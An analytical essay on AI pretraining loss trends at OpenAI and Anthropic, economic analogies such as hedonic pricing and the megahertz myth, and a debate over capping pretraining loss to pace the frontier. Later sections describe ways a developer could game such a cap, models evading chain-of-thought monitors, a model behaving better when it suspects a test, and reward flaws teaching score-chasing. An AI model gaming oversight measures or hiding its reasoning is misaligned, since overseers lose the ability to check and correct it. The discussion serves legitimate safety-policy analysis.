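Suppose a small model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while a large one costs 40 cents and succeeds 90% of the time. If software can check the results for free, a finished task costs 17 cents with the small model and 44 cents with the large one. If an employee has to spend a dollar's worth of time checking each attempt, a finished task costs $1.83 with the small model and $1.56 with the large one. Cheap models therefore suit work that is easy to check. Morningstar's analyst expects developers to start charging for completed tasks instead of tokens, which would make this comparison simpler for buyers.

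Developers also make the choice for users. *Notes and updates on GPT-5* explains that OpenAI released GPT-5 as a family of models with a router, which sends easy questions to a general model and harder ones to a "thinking" model. The general model then answers most questions without the cost and delay of long reasoning.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that models small enough to run on a personal computer matched the best models of less than a year earlier. A developer that stopped improving its best model and competed only on price would soon face rivals whose models anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, though, and thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't be a capable general agent however it is trained.

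In *When will language models be good enough?*, Raffel asks whether users will settle for less capable language models, as airline passengers settled for subsonic jets because supersonic ones cost too much. For many everyday questions, they may. But an AI developer can use distillation to transfer much of a large model's ability to a cheaper one, which Boeing could not do with the speed of a fast aircraft. Better pretraining can therefore be worth paying for even if most buyers never use the largest model.

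## What the pretraining loss curves of 2022 to 2026 show

In November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of 13 base models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. For much of that time, speed, price and reasoning had competed with pretraining for the company's chips. OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out code. This table gives some of the results, with scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, where they are available:

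| Model | Year | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | 40.3% | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 46.7% | – |
| Internal model | unreleased | 0.732 | 48.1% | – |

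The loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, by only 0.008 in the 25 months from GPT-4 to o3, and by 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's almost three years later, and that the improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, presumably because OpenAI built both on one base model. If so, the flat line does not reflect repeated attempts to improve pretraining, because each product released on the same base model adds another point at the same height to the chart.

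The AECI scores show how much OpenAI gained without a better base model. o1 scores 15.5 points more than GPT-4o at the same loss. GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, scores 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, so reasoning raised the score more than the better base model did. If the two gains were additive, a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 would have scored about 152, slightly more than o3.

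### Anthropic's loss

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December. Three Sonnet models have the same loss, 0.279, while their AECI scores rise from 130 to 140.5. The later Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale RL made models much more capable but hardly changed their loss, according to the Swedish technology news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

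Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different text, so Anthropic's 0.279 does not mean that its models are better than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by 15% from the Sonnet models to Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's fell by 16% from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, but these percentages aren't comparable either. Each text has its own unknown minimum loss, so one company may have achieved a much larger share of the possible reduction than the other.

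The shapes of the curves are easier to compare. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

### How sharp was the break?

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the internal model. The slope was 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as steep, but Techkoll gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

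The ratio is uncertain because few models come after the break and the earlier losses don't fall on a straight line. The slope of 0.022 averages a steep drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the flat stretch that followed. Between GPT-4 and o3, the loss fell by about 0.004 a year, and in 2026 it fell about 40 times as fast.

But the fall in 2026 was not clearly faster than the first drop. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by about 0.08 a year if GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, as Epoch AI has it, or by about 0.28 a year if it dates from the launch of ChatGPT that November. METR's figure of 0.156 lies between the two.

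We can also measure the pace by following only the best base model so far. GPT-4.5 set a record of 0.876 in February 2025, about 0.114 below GPT-3.5. GPT-6.2 Astra was another 0.115 lower by November 2026. The first fall took 27 to 35 months, again depending on which date is used for GPT-3.5, and the second took 21. By this measure, progress sped up by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.7.

Mowshowitz also observes that GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5. The first part of the 2026 fall therefore returned OpenAI to a level it had reached a year earlier, though perhaps with a model that was cheaper to run. That part was a little under a fifth of the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the rest took loss below any level OpenAI had reached before.

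### Capability sped up at a different time

OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, but the main acceleration in capabilities came in 2024, when the loss was flat.

Epoch AI tested for that acceleration in April 2026 by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability. It fitted each curve only to the data up to a certain date, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This guards against choosing a complicated curve merely because it fits every past point.

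Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit for each was two straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models, with the second line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and RL is easiest to apply. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

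Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI rather than the whole industry. OpenAI's models overtook everyone else's and for a while usually had the best score in the industry. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so it caught up once its rate doubled in late 2025.

People have attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist points out that nobody explained OpenAI's similar acceleration that way, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough, and asks why Anthropic's should not also be an effect of RL that arrived later. Kaplan's three Sonnet models fit this account in that they show RL could raise Anthropic's scores at constant loss, but they don't show when Anthropic began to use RL on a much larger scale.

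### Why did the 2026 fall not show up in capability scores?

According to Techkoll, METR found no break in either the ECI or its own capability index, the MCI, when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly. This is surprising if a better base model makes a better finished model. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the AECI score rose by 10 points. At that rate, a fall in loss of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year, more than three times as fast as the best ECI score has been rising.

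One pair of models is a poor basis for an exchange rate, and GPT-4.5 may have gained some of its points from better post-training. The gap is still large enough to need an explanation.

In a note on 5 December 2026, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A model that is good at this can keep improving its answer as it writes more, while a weaker one repeats itself or drifts off topic. The ECI and MCI let models use output tokens flexibly, so progress in this skill can raise scores even if the base model hardly changes. OpenAI's models have varied in how much of their progress came from better base models and how much from better use of tokens.

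Suppose that in 2025 better base models added 2 points to an index and better use of output tokens added 12, and that in 2026 they added 9 and 5. The index would rise by 14 points in both years, and nobody could tell from it alone that pretraining had started to improve again.

Limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens could test the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should rise slowly until 2025 and faster in 2026. It also depends on the second source of progress having slowed at about the time the first sped up. METR describes notes of this kind as unfinished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research reports.

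dprkay raises a less flattering possibility for the indices, which is that they tend to produce straight lines whatever happens. People who write benchmarks respond to the latest models, and developers train models to do well on the latest benchmarks. If that keeps scores close to a steady trend, a real acceleration could be hard to see.

### What the rival explanations predict

Seven explanations for OpenAI's curve are worth comparing:

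| Explanation | During the flat stretch | At its end |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting ceiling | More compute brings almost no improvement | No large fall |
| Effort moved to RL | Few new base models, while reasoning improves | Loss falls once effort returns |
| Too few chips | No very large training runs | The fall begins as new data centres open |
| Failed attempts and stored research | Large runs that improve the loss less than they should | A sudden fall, then a slower pace |
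| Measurement artefact | Progress on other text | A much smaller fall on other text |
| Better data and algorithms | Gradual improvement | Faster improvement after a new discovery |
| AI-assisted research | No effect | A fall that gets steeper as AI tools improve |

Several predictions overlap. For example, a company that moved its effort to RL would have few large training runs, and so would a company without enough chips.

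### A measurement artefact

The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is simple to correct for if one knows how many tokens each tokenizer produces from the same text:

loss per character = loss per token × number of tokens ÷ number of characters

Suppose the newer tokenizer splits OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.91 ÷ 0.95, or 0.958 per token. GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a substantial improvement, so the first half of the flat stretch would largely disappear.

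The same effect could not easily explain the fall in 2026. If the model had not improved, a new tokenizer would have had to split the code into about 19% *more* tokens to produce the whole drop from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

Toby Ord objects that OpenAI measured the loss on code. Recent models train on more code, so they may have improved more on this test than on other text. Ivanov checked this with open-weight models on three collections of recent text: web pages, code and miscellaneous text. Models that predicted one collection well usually predicted the others well too, and the choice of collection made little difference to the estimate of progress at constant loss.

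This only partly answers the objection. Each of Ivanov's collections combined three datasets, and the results for single datasets did not always agree as closely. OpenAI used a single, fairly small dataset from one company's codebase. Newer models might also predict that code better if their training text contained more programs in the same style.

Anthropic's loss, measured on different text, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, which is the best evidence that OpenAI's fall that year was real. An artefact may have exaggerated both OpenAI's flat stretch and its fall, but it probably didn't create both.

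### A lasting ceiling

Early in 2025, an analyst with OpenAI's figures could have made a reasonable case that pretraining was close to its limit. If a developer divides its compute well between parameters and training text, the scaling law that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted implies that

loss − floor ∝ compute^(−0.178)

Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 34% of the remaining distance to the floor. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, and its loss was 0.034 lower. If that was 34% of the distance, GPT-4's loss was 0.10 above the floor, and the floor was about 0.81.

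GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761 and the internal model's is 0.732, both well below the supposed floor. The calculation could have gone wrong in several ways. A law based on older models and ordinary text may not apply to OpenAI's code. The tokenizer change may have hidden part of GPT-4.5's improvement. GPT-4.5's training may also have used compute inefficiently. With the 5% figure from the earlier example, the same method gives a floor of about 0.71, and no model in the series has gone below that.

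Anthropic's curve is also evidence against an industry-wide ceiling. Its loss kept falling while OpenAI's was flat, although both companies could read the same published research and buy similar chips. But Anthropic may have had more room to improve. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023, so Anthropic was probably behind at the start. The two companies' losses are not comparable, so we can't tell whether Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI or passing it.

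### Effort moved to reinforcement learning

AECI scores rose at constant loss at both companies, as one would expect if effort had moved to RL. That move explains the second half of the flat stretch better than the first. OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4. Between those releases, the loss was flat and the best capability scores were not rising quickly either. GPT-4 led the ECI for a year, which is still the longest lead of any model, according to Epoch AI. The next longest, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

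OpenAI may have redirected its effort towards attributes other than loss in those 18 months. GPT-4o had almost the same loss as GPT-4 but was much cheaper and faster to use. The company must also have worked on RL for some time before releasing o1. Either kind of work would leave the loss flat without immediately raising capability scores.

GPT-4.5 is harder to fit into this account. OpenAI trained its base model with ten times the compute of GPT-4, so at least some of the effort to improve pretraining continued. OpenAI has not published how it split its researchers and chips between pretraining and RL, so outsiders can't check how much effort moved from one to the other.

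### Too few chips

Until 2024, even the largest training clusters probably had no more than about 30,000 H100 chips. A cluster of that size can do about 10²⁶ operations in four months, around five times what training GPT-4 is thought to have taken. OpenAI therefore could not have trained a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2024.

This explains why there was no very large jump, but not why the loss barely moved. Even with a floor as high as 0.7, the scaling law implies that five times as much compute should have lowered GPT-4o's loss by about 0.05. OpenAI evidently did not use its chips that way for most of the models it released.

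The timing of the recovery fits a chip shortage fairly well, since the first large data centre in Abilene opened a few months before the loss began to fall. But more chips can't fully explain faster progress at every company. dprkay quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic's acceleration in capabilities was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". METR was describing capability scores rather than loss, so OpenAI's pretraining could still have depended on new chips.

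### Failed attempts and stored research

gw's catch-up account is the most specific explanation of OpenAI's curve. It starts with two years in which the company tried to scale up pretraining and failed, and ends with several larger training runs in quick succession, which used stored research and chips that OpenAI already had.

gw cites the research firm SemiAnalysis for the failures. For the stored research, gw relies on Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who described a model with the internal name Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to METR's break. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining followed five or six months later, long enough for another large training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of an earlier model in the same series, likewise credits "years of research and big bets" in pretraining,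 RL and alignment. Companies tend to describe new products this way, so neither statement is strong evidence by itself.

The loss figures give some independent support. GPT-4o makes a better comparison for GPT-4.5 than GPT-4 does, because it used the newer tokenizer. Suppose GPT-4.5 had ten times GPT-4o's compute. The scaling law then gives these results for three possible floors:

| Floor | Expected loss of GPT-4.5 | Actual loss | Extra compute needed to get from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra |
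|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.876 | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.876 | 21 times |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.876 | 380 times |

GPT-4.5 did worse than expected in every row. It improved on GPT-4o by only as much as the law predicts for about 1.5 to 2.3 times the compute, which is consistent with a partly failed attempt to scale up. If the floor is 0.5, a fully successful run could have come close to GPT-6.2 Astra's loss by early 2025.

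These numbers are rough. GPT-4o may have used more compute than GPT-4, or a training mix with more code, and either would make GPT-4.5 look worse by comparison. By contrast, tmychow found that GPT-4.5's benchmark scores were at least as good as expected from its extra compute. A large general model might learn many facts that help on benchmarks but do little to help it predict OpenAI's code.

gw calls this account the null hypothesis and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out, but doesn't claim that it is definitely true. It predicts that the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its stored research. The record lows suggest that this may account for much of the recovery. If the pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 had continued, the best loss in November 2026 would have been between 0.79 and 0.81. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 is lower, so OpenAI did more than return to its old trend.

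### Better data and algorithms

The last column of the table also makes it doubtful that compute alone explains the fall. OpenAI's total stock of chips grew 17-fold in 2024 and 2025, but the company needed most of them for other work. Unless the floor is low, larger training runs could not have produced the whole improvement.

Better data and training methods can make up the difference. Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from recipes in small models. Together, these amount to a 44-fold gain over six years, or a little under twofold a year. Two years of progress at that rate would be worth about 3.5 times as much compute. With eight times as much actual compute, the total would be equivalent to 28 times, which is enough for a floor of 0.6 but far too little for one of 0.7.

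This explanation on its own predicts a gradual fall, because published methods and data improved throughout the flat stretch. A sudden fall would require OpenAI to have made an unusually important discovery in late 2025 or early 2026, or to have applied older discoveries late. The second possibility is the same as gw's stored research explanation. A gain from better data would also be easy to mistake for something else. If OpenAI added more code to its training text, the loss on its own code would fall without an equal improvement elsewhere, as Ord suspects. Raschka lists the amount of code in the training mix among the unglamorous choices that may bring further gains.

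### AI-assisted research

AI systems may have made OpenAI's researchers faster. If so, this would be the most important explanation, because the acceleration might continue, but it doesn't fit well with when the fall in loss began. A new pretraining method needs experiments and then a training run of several months before it can affect a released model. dprkay guesses that progress in pretraining takes three to six months longer to appear than progress in post-training. To explain a break in February 2026, AI assistance would have had to make a large difference by the autumn of 2025 at the latest.

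Heavy use of AI in research seems to be more recent. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that daily token spending by a researcher at the company's 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500. That figure probably uses customer prices, so the cost to OpenAI would be lower. It also doesn't measure how much faster researchers work with AI. Still, the timing makes it more plausible that AI assistance contributed to the latest models than to GPT-5.3.

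More direct evidence exists for Anthropic, but little of it is public. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. dprkay notes that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring as an important factor, and another favoured a "non-AI factor" that Anthropic had redacted.

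### Which explanations survive

OpenAI's models did not face a lasting limit near their old loss. GPT-4.5 was already below 0.90 in early 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra and the internal model went much lower. Anthropic's models did not face a lasting limit at 0.279 either. OpenAI may still have faced a temporary obstacle, because the methods and clusters of 2024 may not have been able to produce the losses of 2026 at any price it could afford.

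Redirected effort very probably contributed to the plateau, since both companies made large gains from RL at constant loss. But it doesn't explain GPT-4.5, the slow first year after GPT-4, or the sudden fall in loss. Most likely, OpenAI put much of its effort into RL and cheaper models, had less success than it hoped when it scaled up pretraining, and recovered in 2026 with more chips and with methods it had been developing for some time. We can't tell from the loss figures how much each of these mattered.

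Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis. That would make it much closer to Foster's S-curve, which plots performance against effort. If the models from the flat stretch all used about the same compute, then OpenAI either chose not to scale up or lacked the chips. If later models used much more compute but reached almost the same loss, OpenAI did scale up and gained little from it.

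## Why observers and producers watch different numbers

Outsiders usually settle on a number that is easy to collect and to compare across makers. A camper in a shop can read a tent's weight off the label, but finding out how long its seams last takes years of camping. People also keep using an old number after they know its faults, because its long record lets them draw a trend. They can plot 30 years of clock speeds, but a better measure invented today has only a single point.

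The number observers watch was often a good guide in the past. While Dennard scaling held, smaller transistors were faster and cheaper and used less power, so a buyer who knew only a chip's clock speed could guess the rest fairly well. Those guesses became unreliable when extra speed began to require a lot of power and designers had to choose between higher speed and lower power use.

Producers care about the headline metric only as far as it makes them money or keeps them within the law. Sometimes it makes them a lot of money, which is why Detroit advertised horsepower and phone makers advertised megapixels. But Boeing sells to airlines that compare running costs, and a carmaker has to satisfy regulators as well as drivers. Their profits depend on many attributes of their products, and the best mix changes with fuel prices, rules and fashion.

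### Putting a price on each characteristic

In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that people want goods for their characteristics, and that each good is a bundle of them. One tent might be light but wear out quickly, while another is heavy but lasts for years. Whether tents have improved then depends on how much each characteristic is worth.

Market prices give one answer. Economists compare many products on sale and estimate how much the price rises with each characteristic when the others stay the same. Andrew Court did this for American cars in 1939 and called the result a hedonic price index. Zvi Griliches revived the method in 1961, and in the 1980s US government statisticians, working with IBM, began to use it for computers. A common version is

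ln(price) = Dₜ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is a characteristic, and each b measures how much the price rises with it. Dₜ has a separate value for each year and tracks the price of a product with fixed characteristics. A hedonic index therefore measures what buyers get for their money. Knittel's equation for cars has the same form but with fuel economy in place of price on the left, so it measures what engineers could build.

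The tent maker can serve as an example, with values in dollars to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose buyers pay 50 cents for each gram saved, $15 for each extra year of life and $4 for each minute saved in putting the tent up:

| | Old tent | New tent | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2,000 g | 2,000 g | $0 |
| Expected life | 6 years | 10 years | $60 |
| Time to put up | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | $20 |
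| Price | $300 | $320 | – |

The tent's weight is flat and its price has risen by 7%. But at the old valuations a tent this good would have sold for $380, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 16%.

The adjustment covers only recorded characteristics. If the maker had also switched to a cheap coating that leaks after two seasons, and nobody had collected data on waterproofing, the calculation would still show a 16% fall. A missing characteristic can also distort the values estimated for the others. If light tents tend to have better zips and zip quality isn't recorded, some of what buyers seem to pay for lightness is for the zips.

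Changing tastes are harder to handle, because better data won't remove the problem. Suppose that by the time the new tent appears, buyers pay only $5 for an extra year and $2 for a minute saved. The old tent would then sell for $290, 3% less than before. The quality-adjusted price has fallen by 16% at the old valuations and by 3% at the new ones, and both figures are correct. Statisticians often take a geometric average, here a fall of 10%, which is a reasonable convention but doesn't establish how much better the new tent is.

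Prices also reflect what a characteristic costs to make and how much competition there is, as the economist Sherwin Rosen stressed in 1974. They leave out benefits to people other than the buyer. For example, a catalytic converter is worth more to the people who breathe a city's air than to the driver who pays for it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index resembles a hedonic index, but its weights depend on how difficult the benchmarks are for AI models, not on what users would pay for the abilities involved. The index excludes price and latency, so halving both would not improve a developer's score.

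### The megahertz myth

PC buyers went on using clock speed for years after it had become a poor guide to performance. What matters to a user is

performance = clock speed × work done per clock cycle

Within one family of chips, the work done per cycle hardly changes, so the chip with the faster clock performs better. But work per cycle can differ greatly between designs. When Intel launched the Pentium 4 in November 2000, at 1.4 and 1.5 GHz, the company's 1 GHz Pentium III beat it in some programs, because the new design's long pipeline did less in each cycle.

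Apple, whose computers used PowerPC chips with slow clocks, popularised the phrase "megahertz myth" at a trade show in July 2001. An 867 MHz Macintosh finished a series of image-editing tasks before a PC with a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4. Apple had chosen the tasks, so this was weak evidence about other programs, but Apple was right that clock speed alone does not determine how fast a computer runs programs.

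AMD had the same problem, so in October 2001 it began selling its Athlon XP processors under model numbers, such as 1800+ for a chip that ran at 1.53 GHz. Officially the number compared the chip with AMD's earlier Athlons, but most buyers took it to mean "as fast as a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4". At first that reading was fair or even understated the chip's performance.

Unlike clock speed, the new number had the weakness that the seller chose it. Between the Athlon XP 1500+ of 2001 and the 2.2 GHz Athlon XP 3200+ of 2003, AMD's model number rose by 113% and the clock speed by 65%. A larger cache and a faster connection to memory justified part of the difference, but reviewers found that the 3200+ often lost to a 3 GHz Pentium 4. Anyone could check a clock speed with free software, but checking a model number required a set of benchmarks, and people could dispute which ones to include.

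Intel stopped labelling its processors by clock speed in 2004, the year it cancelled Tejas. By then it was selling the efficient Pentium M for laptops. A customer who compared gigahertz would have thought the Pentium M was much slower than a Pentium 4, though it often wasn't.

### Goodhart's law

As long as shoppers compared gigahertz, Intel had a commercial reason to favour designs with fast clocks, even if each cycle achieved less. This is close to Goodhart's law, that a measure loses its value once people use it as a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, originally observed in 1975 that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down when the authorities relied on them for control.

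For example, at times between 1973 and 1980 the Bank of England penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, under a scheme that bankers called the corset. The banks responded by helping customers lend and borrow in ways that didn't count as deposits. The official figure for the money supply therefore understated its growth, then jumped in the summer of 1980 when the Bank removed the corset.

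A measure can also stop working as a target without anyone gaming it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on advanced AI, both use 10²⁶ training operations as the threshold for their strictest duties. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than this, often much less, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which have contributed so much that a training run's compute is now a worse guide to capability than its pretraining loss. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. That would cover more models for now, but further improvements in algorithms would eventually make the new threshold outdated too.

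### Pachocki's case for a limit on loss

Several AI companies now talk of "pacing the frontier", which means slowing development of the most advanced models so that safety work can keep up. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures partly to give such an effort a shared measure. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

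Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage, which gives a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 as the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. OpenAI's unreleased model was close to that range in November, at 0.732. At the 2026 pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimate, OpenAI would get from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. At the 2022 to 2025 pace, reaching 0.70 would have taken about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 well over two years.

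Loss has advantages for this purpose. Unlike a benchmark score, it has no ceiling at 100%. It may also give some warning of abilities that no test covers. A developer can measure it before RL begins, and can estimate it from smaller training runs before paying for the large one. A limit on abilities, by contrast, would apply only once the model was finished.

The need to monitor models is a further reason to limit pretraining in particular. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of bad intentions. Pachocki (2026) reports in *An Alien Mind* that this is becoming less reliable, partly because models with better pretraining are much smarter even when they write no reasoning. A monitor can't read steps that the model never wrote down. If lower loss weakens the main tool for catching misbehaviour, it makes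 sense to hold the loss steady until there is a replacement.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems that Pachocki acknowledges. Figures from different companies are hard to compare, a level of loss doesn't correspond to any particular danger, the measure leaves out progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low loss can go. On the second problem, Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

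The comparison problem is probably the easiest to solve. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If one company's tokenizer produces 20% more tokens than another's from the same text, two equally good models might have losses per token of 0.76 and 0.63, and only the first would exceed a limit of 0.68. Measuring loss per character removes this difference, and OpenAI employees quickly said that an adjustment would be simple. The companies would also have to agree on a shared test text.

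### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he doesn't think it works as a limit. The plainest reason is that loss doesn't measure what RL adds. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's test would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also expects pretraining loss to be easy to distort. A company facing this limit would want its loss to look *worse*, the reverse of the usual example of Goodhart's law, in which people push a score up. According to 机器之心's summary of some of the methods Kaplan describes, a developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, switch to a method that doesn't predict one token at a time, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. All of these could raise the measured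 loss without weakening the model after RL, and a company might make some of these changes innocently. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by raising it. To look weaker on the ECI, it would have to sell a worse product or falsify its results, which auditors would find more easily.

Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur. In a subtler version, one token in a thousand contains a Z, and the model gives each of these a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The loss on such a token is about 46, which adds 0.046 to the average. A model that would otherwise score 0.69 would then score about 0.74 and appear to be safely outside Pachocki's range.

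An auditor who looked at the loss on individual tokens would catch this trick immediately. Other cases would be harder to judge, such as a company that changes its training objective for its own reasons. Davidmanheim, commenting on the post, still considers pretraining loss harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial. Enforcing the limit would therefore require auditors with access to the training code and data, or a lot of trust.

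Kaplan's last objection is that companies that can't improve pretraining will probably take a smaller base model and apply much more RL to it. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit doesn't apply. He thinks this could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called RL environments. A mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase the score instead of doing what people want, and more RL amplifies the mistake.

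His evidence comes from four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores better:

| Model, from the smallest base to the largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores improve as the base model gets stronger. Kaplan calls this preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also changes the base model while keeping later training broadly similar. A limit on loss would instead lead to smaller base models with much heavier RL, which is the case he is worried about, and nobody has published a test of that.

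On monitoring, Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls, and adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But he argues that stronger pretraining also produces stronger monitors. That may be true, but a better monitor helps only if the model still writes out reasoning for it to read, or if it can detect misbehavior from the model's actions alone.

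### What a limit would leave growing

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, consider a simple version of the proposal in which companies would not train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think it would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing down. One concern is that today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then get around the limit.

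Their other main worry is what they call overhang. Researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods while the limit held, and the unused methods would pile up. If a company later broke the limit, or the industry relaxed it, loss could fall very quickly, much as gw thinks it did at OpenAI in 2026. Rivals could also steal the methods in the meantime. According to Lorica, Anthropic raises the same problem. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, but they think a limit with overhang is better than no limit because the delay itself has value.

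Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers limiting the compute that companies may use, or making them wait before using a new model. Neither requires measuring how capable a model is, although Larsen and colleagues note that both build up their own overhang of unused chips or unused models.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning alongside other measures, such as the ECI, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and the share of AI research done by AI. Outside evaluators with employee-level access would examine internal models before release. Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" leaves room for most of this, so the two differ mainly over how much weight to give loss. Kaplan is more convincing on the limit itself, since a company could evade it at little expense and keep improving its models through RL. But most of his own measures come after a model has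 finished training, and Pachocki is concerned that some models may be unsafe to finish.

### A flat line on purpose

A company may also stop improving a metric because it has decided to wait. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment, and wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

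Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it down, with legislation requiring other companies to slow down too. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

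A six-week delay would hardly show on a chart. Anthropic's lowest published loss, counting internal models, fell from 0.250 in April to 0.225 in November. At that rate, six weeks of progress would lower the loss by about 0.005, roughly the gap between one recent model and the next.

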